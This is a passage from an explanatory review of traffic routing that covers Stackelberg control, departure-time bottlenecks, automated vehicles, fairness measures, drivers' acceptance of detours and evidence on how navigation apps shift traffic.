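An operator with 30 per cent of the traffic would achieve little in a rush that lasted all day, because private drivers would offset its effect after the first hour. A one-hour rush ends before they can do so. The steady-flow threshold is therefore too high for short peaks if the operator acts before the queue forms.

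In *A Stackelberg Strategy for Routing Flow over Time* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Anshelevich, 2010), the leader lowers the capacity of some roads instead of routing vehicles, and drivers then choose their own routes. The leader first computes the quickest flow, the plan that gets a given number of vehicles to the destination soonest. This plan uses each road at a constant rate. The leader cuts the road's capacity to that rate, which keeps vehicles from reaching the next road faster than it can take them. Signals that limit how many vehicles may enter a motorway work on a similar principle.

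With these capacities, the last vehicle arrives at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as late as in the quickest flow. An example by Koch and Skutella shows that this bound cannot be improved under the same condition on capacities. The sum of all arrival times, counted from the start of the rush, is at most 2e/(e − 1), or about 3.16, times its minimum. The leader cannot force the exact optimum by cutting capacities, because drivers can still enter a road faster than its capacity allows them to leave and form a queue.

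On the direct road and the detour, the last private driver arrives after 80 minutes. The quickest flow takes 74 minutes, because in the last six minutes everyone takes the direct road, even though they have to queue there. The ratio of the two times is only 1.08. The strategy would cut the detour's capacity from 30 vehicles a minute to 20, which has no effect because no more than 20 a minute use it anyway. Bhaskar and colleagues' proof requires a single origin and destination and a constant inflow.

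Queues in these models have no length, but a real queue can fill a street and block the junction behind it. Antonsen (2015), in *Selfish Routing on Dynamic Flows*, recommends adding physical queues for traffic forecasting. Bressan and Nguyen (2015), in *Optima and Equilibria for Traffic Flow on Networks with Backward Propagating Queues*, include them by giving each junction limited room, and prove that an optimal traffic pattern exists in their model.

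### Choosing when to leave

Commuters can also avoid a queue by travelling earlier or later. In William Vickrey's bottleneck model, travellers use a single road with limited capacity and choose only when to depart. Each traveller's cost is the time spent travelling plus a penalty for arriving early or late. Boyles and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the state in which no traveller can lower their total cost by departing at a different time.

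Suppose that 6,000 commuters all want to cross a bridge at nine o'clock, and the bridge carries 100 vehicles a minute, so the crossings take an hour. Suppose also that commuters dislike a minute of earliness as much as half a minute of queuing, and a minute of lateness as much as two. At equilibrium, the combined penalty for queuing and for being early or late is the same for everyone. The first and last commuters do not queue, so the first crosses 48 minutes early and the last 12 minutes late, each a penalty equivalent to 24 minutes of queuing. The commuter who crosses at nine is neither early nor late, and therefore queues for 24 minutes.

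The queue serves no purpose. If the commuters set out at a rate of 100 a minute and crossed in the same order, everyone would arrive at the same time as before without queueing, and the average cost would be 12.

An operator that controls departure times can remove part of the queue. It gives its own vehicles the earliest and latest crossings, and private drivers compete for the rest:

| Controlled share | Private drivers' cost | Controlled vehicles' average cost | Average for everyone |
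|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | – | 24.0 |
| 0.1 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.3 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | – | 12.0 | 12.0 |

This works from the first controlled vehicle, and private drivers have no reason to undo it, because the operator has taken the least convenient crossings. Nobody is worse off than at the original equilibrium, including the passengers in controlled vehicles. The first of them still has a cost of 24, and the others save queueing time that is worth more to them than the extra earliness or lateness. Changing departure times therefore looks more promising for a small operator than changing routes, at least where customers have some flexibility. The calculation assumes that all commuters have the same preferences, but a parent who has to be at a school gate at nine would not accept a crossing at 8:15.

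*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* analyses altruistic automated vehicles at a bottleneck where departure times are fixed and drivers choose a lane. The bottleneck is a weaving section, where vehicles joining a motorway cross the path of vehicles leaving it. Drivers going straight on in the lane next to the ramp can stay there or move to the inner lane. In the paper's model, which was calibrated with a traffic simulator, too many selfish drivers move over, so the operator tells its vehicles to stay. In the main example, private drivers offset this until the operator controls about 60 per cent of the through vehicles in that lane. Delay then starts to fall, and it reaches its minimum at about 70 per cent.

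As on roads A and B, these thresholds are the shares of vehicles that stay in the lane at the selfish equilibrium and at the optimum. When vehicles differ in how altruistic they are, delay falls in steps, with flat stretches between them. The paper warns that its cost functions suit smoothly flowing traffic and may miss the effects of queues, so the thresholds may not hold when the ramp is badly congested.

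### Vehicles that need less road

A moving vehicle takes up its own length plus the gap to the vehicle ahead. Bıyık and colleagues assume that vehicles are 5 metres long, that human drivers stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, and that automated vehicles stay one second behind. At 90 kilometres an hour, a human-driven vehicle therefore takes up 55 metres of road and an automated vehicle 30. A lane can carry 1,636 human-driven vehicles an hour, 2,118 vehicles if half of them are automated, or 3,000 if all are.

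Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani modelled this kind of capacity in 2017. With a flow of x human-driven and y automated vehicles, the ratio of flow to capacity is x/c₁ + y/c₂, where c₁ is the capacity with only human drivers and c₂ the capacity with only automated vehicles. The Bureau of Public Roads function then becomes

t = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (x/c₁ + y/c₂)⁴)

*Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* uses a linear version, t = b + hx + ay. The ratio µ = a/h measures how much an automated vehicle slows a road compared with a human-driven one. With the figures above, µ is 30/55, or about 0.55.

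The formula removes the guarantee that equilibrium road flows are unique. That guarantee relied on roads becoming slower as they gain traffic. Under the formula, replacing ten human drivers with eleven automated vehicles makes a road faster, even though it carries more traffic.

In one example, a motorway takes x + y/3 and a street takes x + y, where x and y are the amounts of human-driven and automated traffic on that road. Automated vehicles take up as much capacity as human-driven ones on the street because they cannot close up between traffic lights. There is one unit of each kind of vehicle. If all the automated vehicles use the motorway, a third of the human drivers join them and every trip takes 2/3. If all the automated vehicles use the street, all the human drivers take the motorway and every trip takes 1. Both patterns are equilibria because the two roads take the same time in each,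 and there is a range of equilibria between them.

An operator of the automated vehicles could therefore cut total travel time by a third just by choosing the better equilibrium, and none of its passengers would have a slower trip than private drivers. This is an unusually good position for an operator, and private drivers cannot offset the change because it increases road capacity.

The 4/3 limit for linear functions fails too. The system optimum has a total travel time of 1.28 in this example, and the worst equilibrium has 2, so the price of anarchy is 1.57. In the short proof of the 4/3 limit, each road contributes at most a quarter of its equilibrium total. Here the optimum may fill the same road space with automated vehicles, up to 1/µ times as many as human-driven ones. The quarter therefore becomes 1/(4µ), and the limit becomes

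4µ/(4µ − 1)

which is the one that Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani proved. It is 4/3 at µ = 1, about 1.85 at µ = 0.55 and 4 at µ = 1/3. At µ = 1/4 or below, the method gives no limit at all.

### When more capacity makes trips slower

Mehr and Horowitz found that when everyone chooses a route selfishly, replacing human-driven vehicles with automated ones can increase congestion, even though automated vehicles take up less space. This happens, for example, in a variant of Braess's network.

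One unit of traffic crosses the network. Each narrow road takes time x, where x is the flow on it, and each wide road takes 1. The link between the two junctions is now a short motorway, whose travel time equals the flow of human-driven vehicles on it plus a third of the flow of automated ones. On the other roads, both types of vehicle add equally to congestion. With only human drivers, a third of the traffic uses the link and every trip takes 1.67. With only automated vehicles, the link can carry more traffic for the same delay, so 60 per cent of the traffic uses it. This adds traffic to both narrow roads, and every trip takes 1.8.

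Automation has had the same effect as widening the link. The paradox depends on automated vehicles saving more space on some roads than on others. If they save the same proportion everywhere, switching to them is equivalent to reducing the number of vehicles, which never makes trips longer on a network with one origin and one destination.

An operator can keep automation from lengthening trips with control of less traffic than it would need to shorten them. Suppose half the vehicles are automated. If they choose routes selfishly, they may all take the link, and every trip then takes 1.78. An operator that keeps them on their old routes holds the time at 1.67, the same as with no automation. To get below 1.67, it would need to control more than two thirds of the traffic, because until then private drivers fill the link to the same level as before.

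### Leading mixed traffic

*Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* adapts SCALE to such traffic. The operator computes the optimum for both kinds of vehicle, adds up the two flows on each road, and routes an automated flow of α times that total along the road. The paper proves an upper limit on the resulting ratio for networks of any shape with linear functions. At µ = 0.55, the limit falls from 1.85 with no control to 1.77 at α = 0.1 and 1.46 at α = 0.5. When µ is below 1/4, there is no finite limit until the operator controls enough of the traffic, which at µ = 0.2 means more than 13 per cent.

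The strategy does not account for where automated vehicles save the most space. In the example with a motorway and a street, it sends 58 per cent of them to the motorway, and total travel time is 1.61, compared with 1.33 when all of them go there. Both routings are well within the guarantee for this case, a ratio of at most 2. An operator would do better to start with the roads where close following helps most.

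Bıyık and colleagues model mixed traffic on parallel roads that can jam. Passengers in automated vehicles accept a trip that takes up to some multiple of the fastest available time, perhaps in return for a lower fare. An efficient algorithm finds the best routing within that limit. Even a very small tolerance for slower trips can make a very large difference, because diverting a few vehicles may keep a road from jamming.

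Bıyık and colleagues tested this in a traffic simulator with two circular residential roads, one two and a half times as long as the other, and equal numbers of human-driven and automated vehicles. The average trip took about 8.3 minutes in a jammed equilibrium, 3.8 in the best selfish equilibrium and 1.9 when passengers in automated vehicles accepted trips two and a half times as long as the fastest. In a second test with four roads, moving from a jammed equilibrium to the best selfish one cut the average from 6.2 minutes to 2.1. Accepting trips up to 25 per cent longer than the fastest cut it by only another 14 per cent, so most of the gain in that test came from avoiding the jam. They leave open how to move traffic from a bad equilibrium to a good one.

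They also looked for routings that leave room for unexpected traffic. In theory, the best choice was to fill one road entirely with automated vehicles, which would leave room for 21 per cent more traffic, compared with 18 per cent for an alternative. In the simulator, the alternative did better, with 15.4 per cent compared with 13.5 per cent. The formula overestimated road capacity, and the error grew with the share of automated vehicles.

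All these benefits depend on automated vehicles following closely, and none of these studies measured their gaps in ordinary traffic. The headways of one second for automated vehicles and two seconds for human drivers are assumptions. Two seconds also seems too long for human drivers on a busy motorway. Youn and colleagues assumed a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane in Boston, which at 90 kilometres an hour means a gap of 1.6 seconds. With that gap for human drivers, full automation would raise capacity by 50 per cent instead of 83. The largest figure that *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* cites, a threefold increase, is for platoons of connected vehicles, which coordinate their movements. A robotaxi that relies on its own sensors can't coordinate with a human driver ahead, and its developer may prefer a long gap. If it kept a gap of 2.5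 seconds, µ would be 1.23, and a lane full of robotaxis would carry 19 per cent fewer vehicles than the 1,636 an hour for human drivers in Bıyık and colleagues' model.

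## Who takes the slower routes: fairness, compliance and incentives

An operator that works for the public good often sends its own vehicles on slower routes so that private drivers save time. When it keeps 30 per cent of the traffic on the wide road in Pigou's pair, controlled trips take 1 unit of time and private trips take 0.7. Controlled drivers therefore have an incentive to leave the group if they can, and this incentive grows as the routing saves private drivers more time.

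Suppose travellers accept a trip up to 0.1 longer than a private driver's, perhaps because they can read on the way. The difference in travel time between the two roads equals the share of traffic on the wide one. If the operator sends all its vehicles there, its customers start to leave once they make up more than 10 per cent of the traffic. Total travel time then stays at 0.91, which is 36 per cent of the possible saving, even if the operator recruits more people.

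### How to measure unfairness

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, define four measures of unfairness. Each is a ratio, and the value for a network is that of its worst-treated traveller. For the 7,000 drivers who choose between a long road and a short one, the values are:

| Measure | What it compares | At equilibrium | At the system optimum |
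|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded unfairness | Own travel time with that of the fastest traveller on the same trip | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| User-equilibrium unfairness | Own travel time with the time at the Wardrop equilibrium | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Free-flow unfairness | Own travel time with the fastest route on empty roads | 2.10 | 2.23 |
| Normal unfairness | Fixed length of own route with that of the shortest route | 1.00 | 1.00 |

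The fixed length in the last row can be a distance or any travel time that does not depend on current traffic. Here it is the equilibrium travel time, which is 21 minutes on both roads.

At the optimum, the trip takes drivers on the long road 22.3 minutes, only 1.3 minutes more than at equilibrium but 8 minutes more than it takes drivers on the short road. Jahn and colleagues suspect that people care more about the comparison with the short road, because drivers seldom know how long their trip would have taken at equilibrium.

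With linear travel-time functions, loaded unfairness at the optimum is at most two. All used routes for a trip have the same marginal cost at the optimum, and a route's marginal cost is at most twice its travel time, so the slowest used route takes at most twice as long as the fastest. Pigou's two roads reach this limit, with travel times of 1 on the wide road and 1/2 on the narrow one. With the Bureau of Public Roads function, the limit is five.

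### An optimum with limits on detours

Jahn and colleagues propose a compromise, the constrained system optimum:

1. Give every road a fixed length, such as its travel time at equilibrium.
2. For each trip, allow only routes whose length is within a chosen factor of the shortest.
3. Find the lowest total travel time that these routes permit.

With a factor of 1.02, no driver gets a route more than 2 per cent longer than the shortest by this fixed measure. Jahn and colleagues computed the result for Neukölln, a district of Berlin:

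| | Factor of 1.02 | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Total travel time compared with equilibrium | −5.9% | −8.6% |
| Drivers over 10% slower than the fastest on their trip | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Drivers at least 10% slower than at equilibrium | 0.3% | 4.6% |

The compromise keeps about two thirds of the saving and protects most of the drivers whose trips would have become much longer. About 80 per cent of drivers have shorter travel times than at equilibrium. For Berlin as a whole, the same factor saves 2.6 per cent of total travel time, compared with 4.2 per cent at the optimum. These figures are approximate. With a factor of 1.01, the computed total for Berlin was slightly above the equilibrium total, which is impossible for an exact solution because every equilibrium route is allowed.

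The limit applies to the fixed lengths, so actual travel times can differ by much more. In the example with 7,000 drivers, both roads have the same length, so even the strictest factor allows the ordinary optimum, where some drivers take 56 per cent longer than others. On the test networks, however, Jahn and colleagues found that limiting the fixed lengths narrowed the gaps in actual travel time. *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (Schulz, 2006) later showed theoretically that the method is efficient and fair when the lengths are equilibrium travel times. Both results assume a guidance system that every driver uses and obeys.

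### A little concern for others

An app could also rank routes by a mixture of the user's own time and the delay that the user causes. The cost of a road is then

t(f) + λ · f · t′(f)

where λ is the weight on other people's delay. At λ = 0 the app finds the fastest route, and at λ = 1 it finds the route with the lowest marginal cost. If everyone on roads A and B (travel times 1/2 + a and 2b) used such an app, the result would be:

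| Weight λ | Time on A | Time on B | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.015 | 0.970 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.028 | 0.944 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.056 | 0.889 | 89% |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.833 | 100% |

A weight of 0.1 brings a third of the saving, and drivers on A take only 5 per cent longer than drivers on B. An operator that controls a tenth of the traffic and tries only to minimise total travel time achieves nothing on these roads, because private drivers offset its choices. A small sacrifice from everyone can therefore save more time than a large one from a few, but it requires every driver to take part.

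*Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) applied this blended cost to five metropolitan areas. It estimated morning peak demand from mobile phone records and took road data from OpenStreetMap.

| Area | Average trip at equilibrium (minutes) | Average trip at optimum (minutes) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 34.7 | 32.1 | 7.5% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 33.6 | 31.0 | 7.7% |
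| Boston | 27.5 | 26.2 | 4.7% |
| Lisbon | 30.4 | 28.3 | 6.9% |
| Porto | 19.3 | 18.2 | 5.7% |

Çolak and colleagues report that modest weights achieve a large part of these savings in all five areas. They measure how quickly the savings rise with the weight using a Gini index, which is between 30 and 42 per cent. By the usual definition, this means that the average saving across all weights from 0 to 1 is 65 to 71 per cent of the maximum. On roads A and B it would be 77 per cent, so a weight of 0.1 probably achieves somewhat less than a third of the saving in the real cities. Their higher figures, almost 40 per cent of the saving at a weight of 0.1 and about 60 per cent at 0.2, come from a small Braess network with 100 drivers.

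More drivers gain than lose, and tens of thousands save around ten minutes. But the average saving is only one to three minutes, less than the daily variation from weather and traffic lights, so most people would not notice it. A driver who takes a detour is more likely to notice the extra time. On one example trip, from Union Square in San Francisco to the airport, the selfish route takes 20 minutes, the best route for everyone takes 25, and a compromise takes 22.

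The model also tended to predict longer trips than an online map provider did. Çolak and colleagues suggest that real drivers' route choices fall somewhere between the equilibrium and the optimum, in which case drivers already get part of the saving.

### Control through ownership

An operator can get vehicles onto slower routes by owning them, paying their drivers, persuading the drivers or choosing what to tell them.

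An operator has the most control over vehicles it owns. A robotaxi takes the route it is given, so the company needs to forecast only how private drivers will respond and how much delay its passengers will tolerate before they book elsewhere. It can lower fares on slow routes to keep those passengers. However, a passenger cannot easily tell why a car has taken a slow route. The route may ease congestion for the city or save time for the rest of the fleet, and if the fare depends on time, it may also earn the company more.

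### Control through payment

To pay for detours, an operator has to know how much drivers value their time and which route they would have taken anyway. Mistakes about the route are expensive. In the example with 7,000 drivers, paying everyone on the long road the value of eight minutes would produce the system optimum. But 3,376 of the 4,130 drivers paid already used the long road, so 82 per cent of the money would change nobody's route. The payments would total more than twice the value of the time saved. They might also attract people who now take the train.

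If an operator paid only those who switch, drivers would have a reason to pretend that they usually take the short road. The operator would also have to record where drivers go to check that they took the detour.

In *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, Vosough and Roncoli (2024) asked 66 drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam how long a detour they would accept on a 20-minute trip. Some questions included a reward, either €1 in cash or points worth €2 towards city activities, and others included only a message about the benefits. Drivers said they would accept longer detours for a reward, but this was not tested on real trips, because the app used in that later trial offered no rewards. Vosough and Roncoli also cite American work by Wang and colleagues in which large cash coupons appealed more to people with higher incomes or children, and a 10 per cent discount appealed more to people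 without children. Offering everyone the same payment may therefore be a poor design.

### Control through persuasion

Persuading people costs less than paying them but requires knowing more about each person. Mohan, Rakha and Klenk (2019), in *Acceptable Planning*, built a travel assistant that tries to change people's trips without paying them. In their example, a woman drives to work each day. Fifteen minutes before she leaves, the assistant suggests a bus because it is direct, her neighbours use it, she will carry nothing heavy and she cares about emissions. The assistant estimates how likely she is to take the bus and how likely she is to drive. It can measure what she would gain or lose by switching as the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the probabilities are 0.2 for the bus and 0.8 for the car, the value is ln(0.25), or about −1.4, and the recommendation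 is unlikely to succeed.

In a simulation of Los Angeles that used data on human decisions, the assistant reduced delay by 20 per cent. That figure provides little information about detours, because the assistant recommends other means of transport as well as other routes, and a driver who takes the bus frees road space that a driver on a detour still uses.

Drivers often ignore advice meant to save them time. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow* (2019) lists complicated routes, inaccurate maps and badly timed instructions among the likely reasons. It also cites a web survey in which drivers cared most about speed, yet 49.1 per cent chose a fuel-efficient route home when they saw one on a prototype screen. People do not always want the fastest route, so an operator may be able to persuade some drivers to take a slower one.

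### Do people accept detours for the common good?

A research group at TU Delft describes the choice of whether to take a detour as a social dilemma, in which travellers can benefit from other people's detours without making any of their own. Van Essen and colleagues studied this choice by sending 28 commuters in Enschede, in the Netherlands, a route recommendation before the morning drive for five weeks. The message recommended a detour to ease congestion twice a week and the usual route on other days. People took the detour on 31 per cent of the mornings when they received and read that advice, and the usual route on 88 per cent of the mornings when the message recommended it.

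Vosough and Roncoli's app showed drivers the fastest route next to a longer one that avoided residential areas or school zones. Thirty-six people used it, 28 in Helsinki and 8 in Amsterdam. In both experiments, people accepted far fewer detours on real trips than in surveys:

| Experiment | Accepted in a survey | Accepted on real trips |
|---|---|---|
| Enschede, to ease congestion | 57% | 31% |
| Helsinki, to protect streets and schools | 93 to 98% | 47% |
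| Amsterdam, to protect streets and schools | 100% | 62% |

The Helsinki and Amsterdam surveys counted anyone who would accept up to two extra minutes, which partly explains the high numbers. The Amsterdam figure for real trips is very uncertain because the app recorded only 29 route requests there. All the participants were volunteers, and some would have taken the longer route without any advice. A message would therefore probably persuade a smaller share of ordinary drivers.

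It is less clear how much the length of the detour matters. Vosough and Roncoli report that in a survey by Mariotte and colleagues, *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, 80 per cent of people accepted a detour 10 per cent longer than the fastest route. Acceptance fell steadily as detours got longer and dropped sharply once they were more than 30 per cent longer. Ringhand and Vollrath offered drivers a way around a traffic light. Compliance was 60 per cent when the alternative took no longer, so many people refused even a detour that would not delay them, and it fell to 20 per cent when the alternative added as much time as a full red light.

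In Enschede, where detours added two to seven minutes, only 3 of the 13 people who explained a refusal cited the lost time. Others saw no heavy traffic on their usual route or expected the detour to be congested. None said they did not want to help, though few people would admit that. An operator may therefore persuade more drivers by showing that a detour works than by making it a minute shorter.

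If drivers follow 31 per cent of such advice, a service that sends it to a fifth of the traffic controls about 6 per cent. To control the 13 per cent that Sharon and colleagues calculated for the optimum in Sioux Falls, the service would need 42 per cent of all drivers to use it, and they would have to be the right drivers. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* estimates that a service covering all trips could cut total travel time on a large real network by only 3.6 per cent.

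### Control through selective information

An operator can also hide the fastest route, or recommend a slower one without saying so. This requires an accurate idea of what drivers already believe. *Route choice under uncertainty* (Han, Timmermans and colleagues, 2008) reports a computer experiment in which people who expected congestion treated a recommendation as a clue to where other drivers would go. They guessed how many would comply and chose their own route accordingly. A driver told to take the long road may therefore conclude that the short road will be empty.

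Selective information also becomes less effective when a second app shows drivers the fastest route. Drivers may object if they discover that a service sent them a slower way without asking, as the dispute over consent in Google's routing experiment shows.

Honest information can help without requiring drivers to sacrifice time if they know little about traffic. Li, Saad and Lokhov (2020), in *Reducing Urban Traffic Congestion Due To Localized Routing Decisions*, modelled commuters who choose a road at each junction from the traffic on the next stretch and an estimate of the remaining travel time. Other drivers in the model follow central advice. The study measured how long before a fixed deadline vehicles arrived on average, and advice increased this margin by up to 7 to 14 per cent, depending on the network and the traffic. Part of this gain comes from correcting short-sighted choices,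 so it would be smaller among commuters who know the whole city.

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, performance fell slightly as the share of advised drivers approached 100 per cent. More control should never worsen performance, because the operator could reproduce any traffic pattern that arose with less control. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to their search method, which loses useful information about the network when few drivers choose their own routes.

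### When trust changes

Compliance also depends on how earlier advice turned out. *TASR* defines a group's trust as its probability of accepting a recommendation and lets it change over time. After each trip, the group compares its travel time with that of the route it would otherwise have chosen. Trust then rises or falls by a fixed step, 0.25 in the experiments, so two bad experiences can reduce a group's trust from 0.5 to zero. A loss of ten seconds lowers trust as much as a loss of ten minutes, which seems unrealistic.

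In a simulation of a single trip in Sioux Falls, all travellers started with a trust of 0.5. With the trust-aware method, they reached full trust after about 12 recommendations, or about 23 in heavier traffic. Some older strategies, including largest-latency-first, built trust faster but produced slightly more congestion. The average trip was less than 0.2 per cent shorter with the trust-aware method than with SCALE, the next best.

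On the full Sydney network, the new method's advantage over largest-latency-first was about 10 per cent. The comparison favours the new method, because the older ones treated every group with a trust of at least 0.5 as completely obedient. The new method also raises a fairness problem, because it offers faster routes to hesitant groups, who might refuse slower ones, and gives the most trusting group whatever is left. Trusting users would therefore have good reason to become less compliant.

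### Taking turns

Commuters make the same trip many times, so an operator could rotate the slower route among them. In the example with 7,000 drivers, the optimum puts 59 per cent of the traffic on the long road. Over 20 working days, each driver could take the long road 12 times, at 22.3 minutes a trip, and the short road 8 times, at 14.3 minutes. Every driver's average trip would fall by the same amount, from 21 minutes to 19.

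Rotation also helps an operator keep members. If travellers in Pigou's pair accept an average trip up to 0.1 longer than a private driver's, an operator that always sends its members down the wide road can keep only 10 per cent of the traffic. With rotation, it can keep 40 per cent, sending each half of them down the wide road on alternate days. Members then take 0.9 on average, private drivers take 0.8, and the operator achieves 64 per cent of the possible saving instead of 36 per cent.

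Rotation shares the burden fairly among members, but it doesn't stop drivers from refusing to take part, and they still gain by doing so. If all 7,000 drivers take turns, one who quits can use the short road every day and save almost five minutes a trip.

Rotating the slower routes among drivers also treats all days as equal. Ten extra minutes matter more on the way to an airport than on the way home, and an occasional visitor may be given a slower route and never return to get a faster one. An operator could let people postpone their detours, but everyone has a reason to say their trip is urgent. Drivers whose trips have only one sensible route cannot take a turn.

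Both sides find it hard to check that the scheme is working as agreed. The operator must check that members accept their slow days instead of switching the app off. Members must be able to check that they get their fast days, but a two-minute saving is hard to notice when travel times vary by more than that from day to day. The Enschede experiment limited detours to two days a week so that participants would not feel they were always giving way. Participants still refused more than two thirds of the detours, but other drivers' behaviour did not change, so participants never received the benefit that a full scheme would provide.

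### People who live on the detour

A detour also affects people outside the arrangement, such as the villagers whose trip lengthened from 1.25 to 1.30 when an operator sent suburban drivers down their only road. Loaded unfairness does not capture this delay, because all the villagers' trips take equally long. User-equilibrium unfairness does, with a value of 1.04. Neither the four measures nor total travel time accounts for children who walk to school along the road or residents who sleep beside it.

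Rotation and payments to drivers do not help these residents, so their interests need separate consideration. A city has to weigh them against the interests of people on the main road, whose street may become quieter when traffic is diverted. The city could limit the extra traffic on certain streets or close them to controlled vehicles, much as the app in Helsinki and Amsterdam steered drivers away from residential areas and schools.

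Such protection can remove most of a small operator's influence. On roads A, B and C, an operator with a tenth of the traffic gets about half of the possible saving by filling C, a slow road that few private drivers use. If C is a residential street and the city keeps traffic there at the old level, the saving disappears, because private drivers offset whatever the operator does on A and B. A rule that applies only to the operator also gives residents little protection, since private drivers will still use their street whenever it is the fastest way through.

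## What happened when navigation services rerouted traffic

Most navigation services recommend the fastest route for each user, which moves traffic towards a Wardrop equilibrium. A service can also route for the network, sending some users another way to relieve a congested road. Most of the evidence on fastest-route services comes from simulations and traffic counts. Google tested network routing in an experiment on real roads in ten American cities and published the results in 2026.

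### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Arora, Li and colleagues simulated twelve hours of traffic in Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020. In their baseline, vehicles followed routes taken from the location histories of Google users. They then picked vehicles at random, matching the number of drivers who had asked Google Maps for directions at that hour, and gave each vehicle the route that was fastest when it set out.

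Trips by these vehicles took 6.5 per cent less time on average and emitted 1.7 per cent less carbon dioxide. For the vehicles whose route changed, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 per cent. These figures imply that about half the vehicles were already on the recommended route.

Arora and colleagues do not report what happened to the other vehicles. In the simulation, these vehicles kept their old routes, so they could not move onto roads that routed vehicles had left or avoid roads that filled up. Simulated trip times typically differed from real ones by 17 per cent off-peak and 25 per cent at the peak, several times the saving the simulation was meant to measure. Some of this error cancels because it affects both runs.

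Traffic was unusually light because of the pandemic, and the Google team expected larger savings once congestion returned. That expectation is plausible as long as few drivers use the service.

### More users on fewer roads

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, and raised the share of drivers who followed a navigation app from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The routes came from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, one of which is designed to save fuel.

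The simulator gave drivers without an app an imperfect version of the fastest route. It multiplied each road's expected travel time by a random number between one and five, then found the fastest route using those altered times. Two neighbours with the same destination could therefore take quite different routes.

As more drivers followed an app, traffic used fewer roads. The table gives the fall in the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used, and the change in carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic compared with a city where nobody follows an app:

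| City | Fall in segments used at full adoption | Emissions in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12 to 14% | Lowest at 70 to 80% adoption, then slightly higher |
| Milan | 4 to 7% | 19 to 22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps or TomTom; with Bing Maps or Mapbox, about 12% lower at best |
| Rome | 10 to 14% | About 3% lower at the best adoption rate; at higher rates, up to 9% higher with four of the six services |

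Motorways and main arterial roads make up about 6 per cent of these networks. Their share of emissions rose from 18 to 36 per cent in Florence, from 10 to 26 per cent in Milan and from 26 to 34 per cent in Rome.

Concentrating traffic does not always increase emissions. Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated a square grid of streets. When all vehicles made the same trip, emissions kept falling as more of them used navigation apps, even though traffic used fewer streets. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the reduction in emissions levelled off, because the fastest routes of both streams met at the same junctions. Something similar may explain the differences between the cities. In Florence the apps sent drivers to a main road with room for them, while in Rome they sent them to already busy roads.

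In a simulation study that Italy's National Research Council publicised in September 2026, after *Nature Communications* had published it, emissions in Milan's heavy traffic were about a fifth lower when everyone used Google Maps or TomTom than when nobody used an app. The researchers reported higher emissions than without apps only in Rome. Sky TG24's report on the announcement, *Navigatori satellitari fanno male all'ambiente* (2026), overstates the results in its title, which means that satnavs are bad for the environment. An earlier simulation from the same group, Cornacchia, Bohm and colleagues' *How routing strategies impact urban emissions* (2022), found the highest emissions when either everybody or nobody followed the app, and lower ones when about half did.

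The Italian results also depend on how the researchers obtained the routes. They asked the services for directions on future dates, so the recommendations reflected typical traffic and did not respond to jams in the simulation. A service with live data would send drivers elsewhere once a main road filled up, so the simulations probably exaggerate how much traffic concentrates on a given day. Cornacchia and colleagues think the real effect is larger because apps and drivers keep adapting to each other, but the study did not simulate this adaptation.

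### Shortcuts through Californian suburbs

Cabannes (2022) describes nearly the opposite pattern in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley. The thesis argues that apps spread congestion across the network and send drivers onto streets built for local traffic.

In the thesis's model of Los Angeles, drivers without an app stay on the main roads and drivers with one take the fastest route. Cabannes measures how far traffic is from equilibrium by the average time a driver could save by changing route, which falls steadily to zero as app use grows. For one trip in the model, a side road is a useful shortcut until about 35 per cent of drivers have an app, at which point traffic from other trips makes it as slow as the motorway. In a more detailed simulation of the I-210 motorway, the apps' predictions became less useful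 when more than 30 per cent of drivers used apps, because the predictions did not account for the effect of the apps' own advice.

There is some evidence from real roads that navigation services shift traffic onto side roads. Between 2014 and 2017, the number of vehicles leaving the I-210 at one exit in the evening peak tripled. From 2014 to 2015, travel time on the motorway stayed roughly the same, while the alternatives through nearby towns became about 20 per cent slower. This pattern would result if drivers discovered faster side roads and other drivers took their place on the motorway.

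A detector at an exit counts vehicles without recording where they go next, so its counts can't be used to tell drivers following an app from those visiting a new shop. Cabannes calls apps the likely cause of the increase, but warns that the 2014 travel times may be flawed and concludes that there is too little data on complete journeys to measure the overall effect.

Total distance driven can fall while residential streets get busier. Boing Boing (2018) quotes a paper by Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Bayen that found both effects in a model of Los Angeles. As more drivers received directions, the share who spent 10 to 20 minutes of their trip on low-capacity roads rose sharply. These roads normally carry so little traffic that a few diverted drivers increase it by a large proportion.

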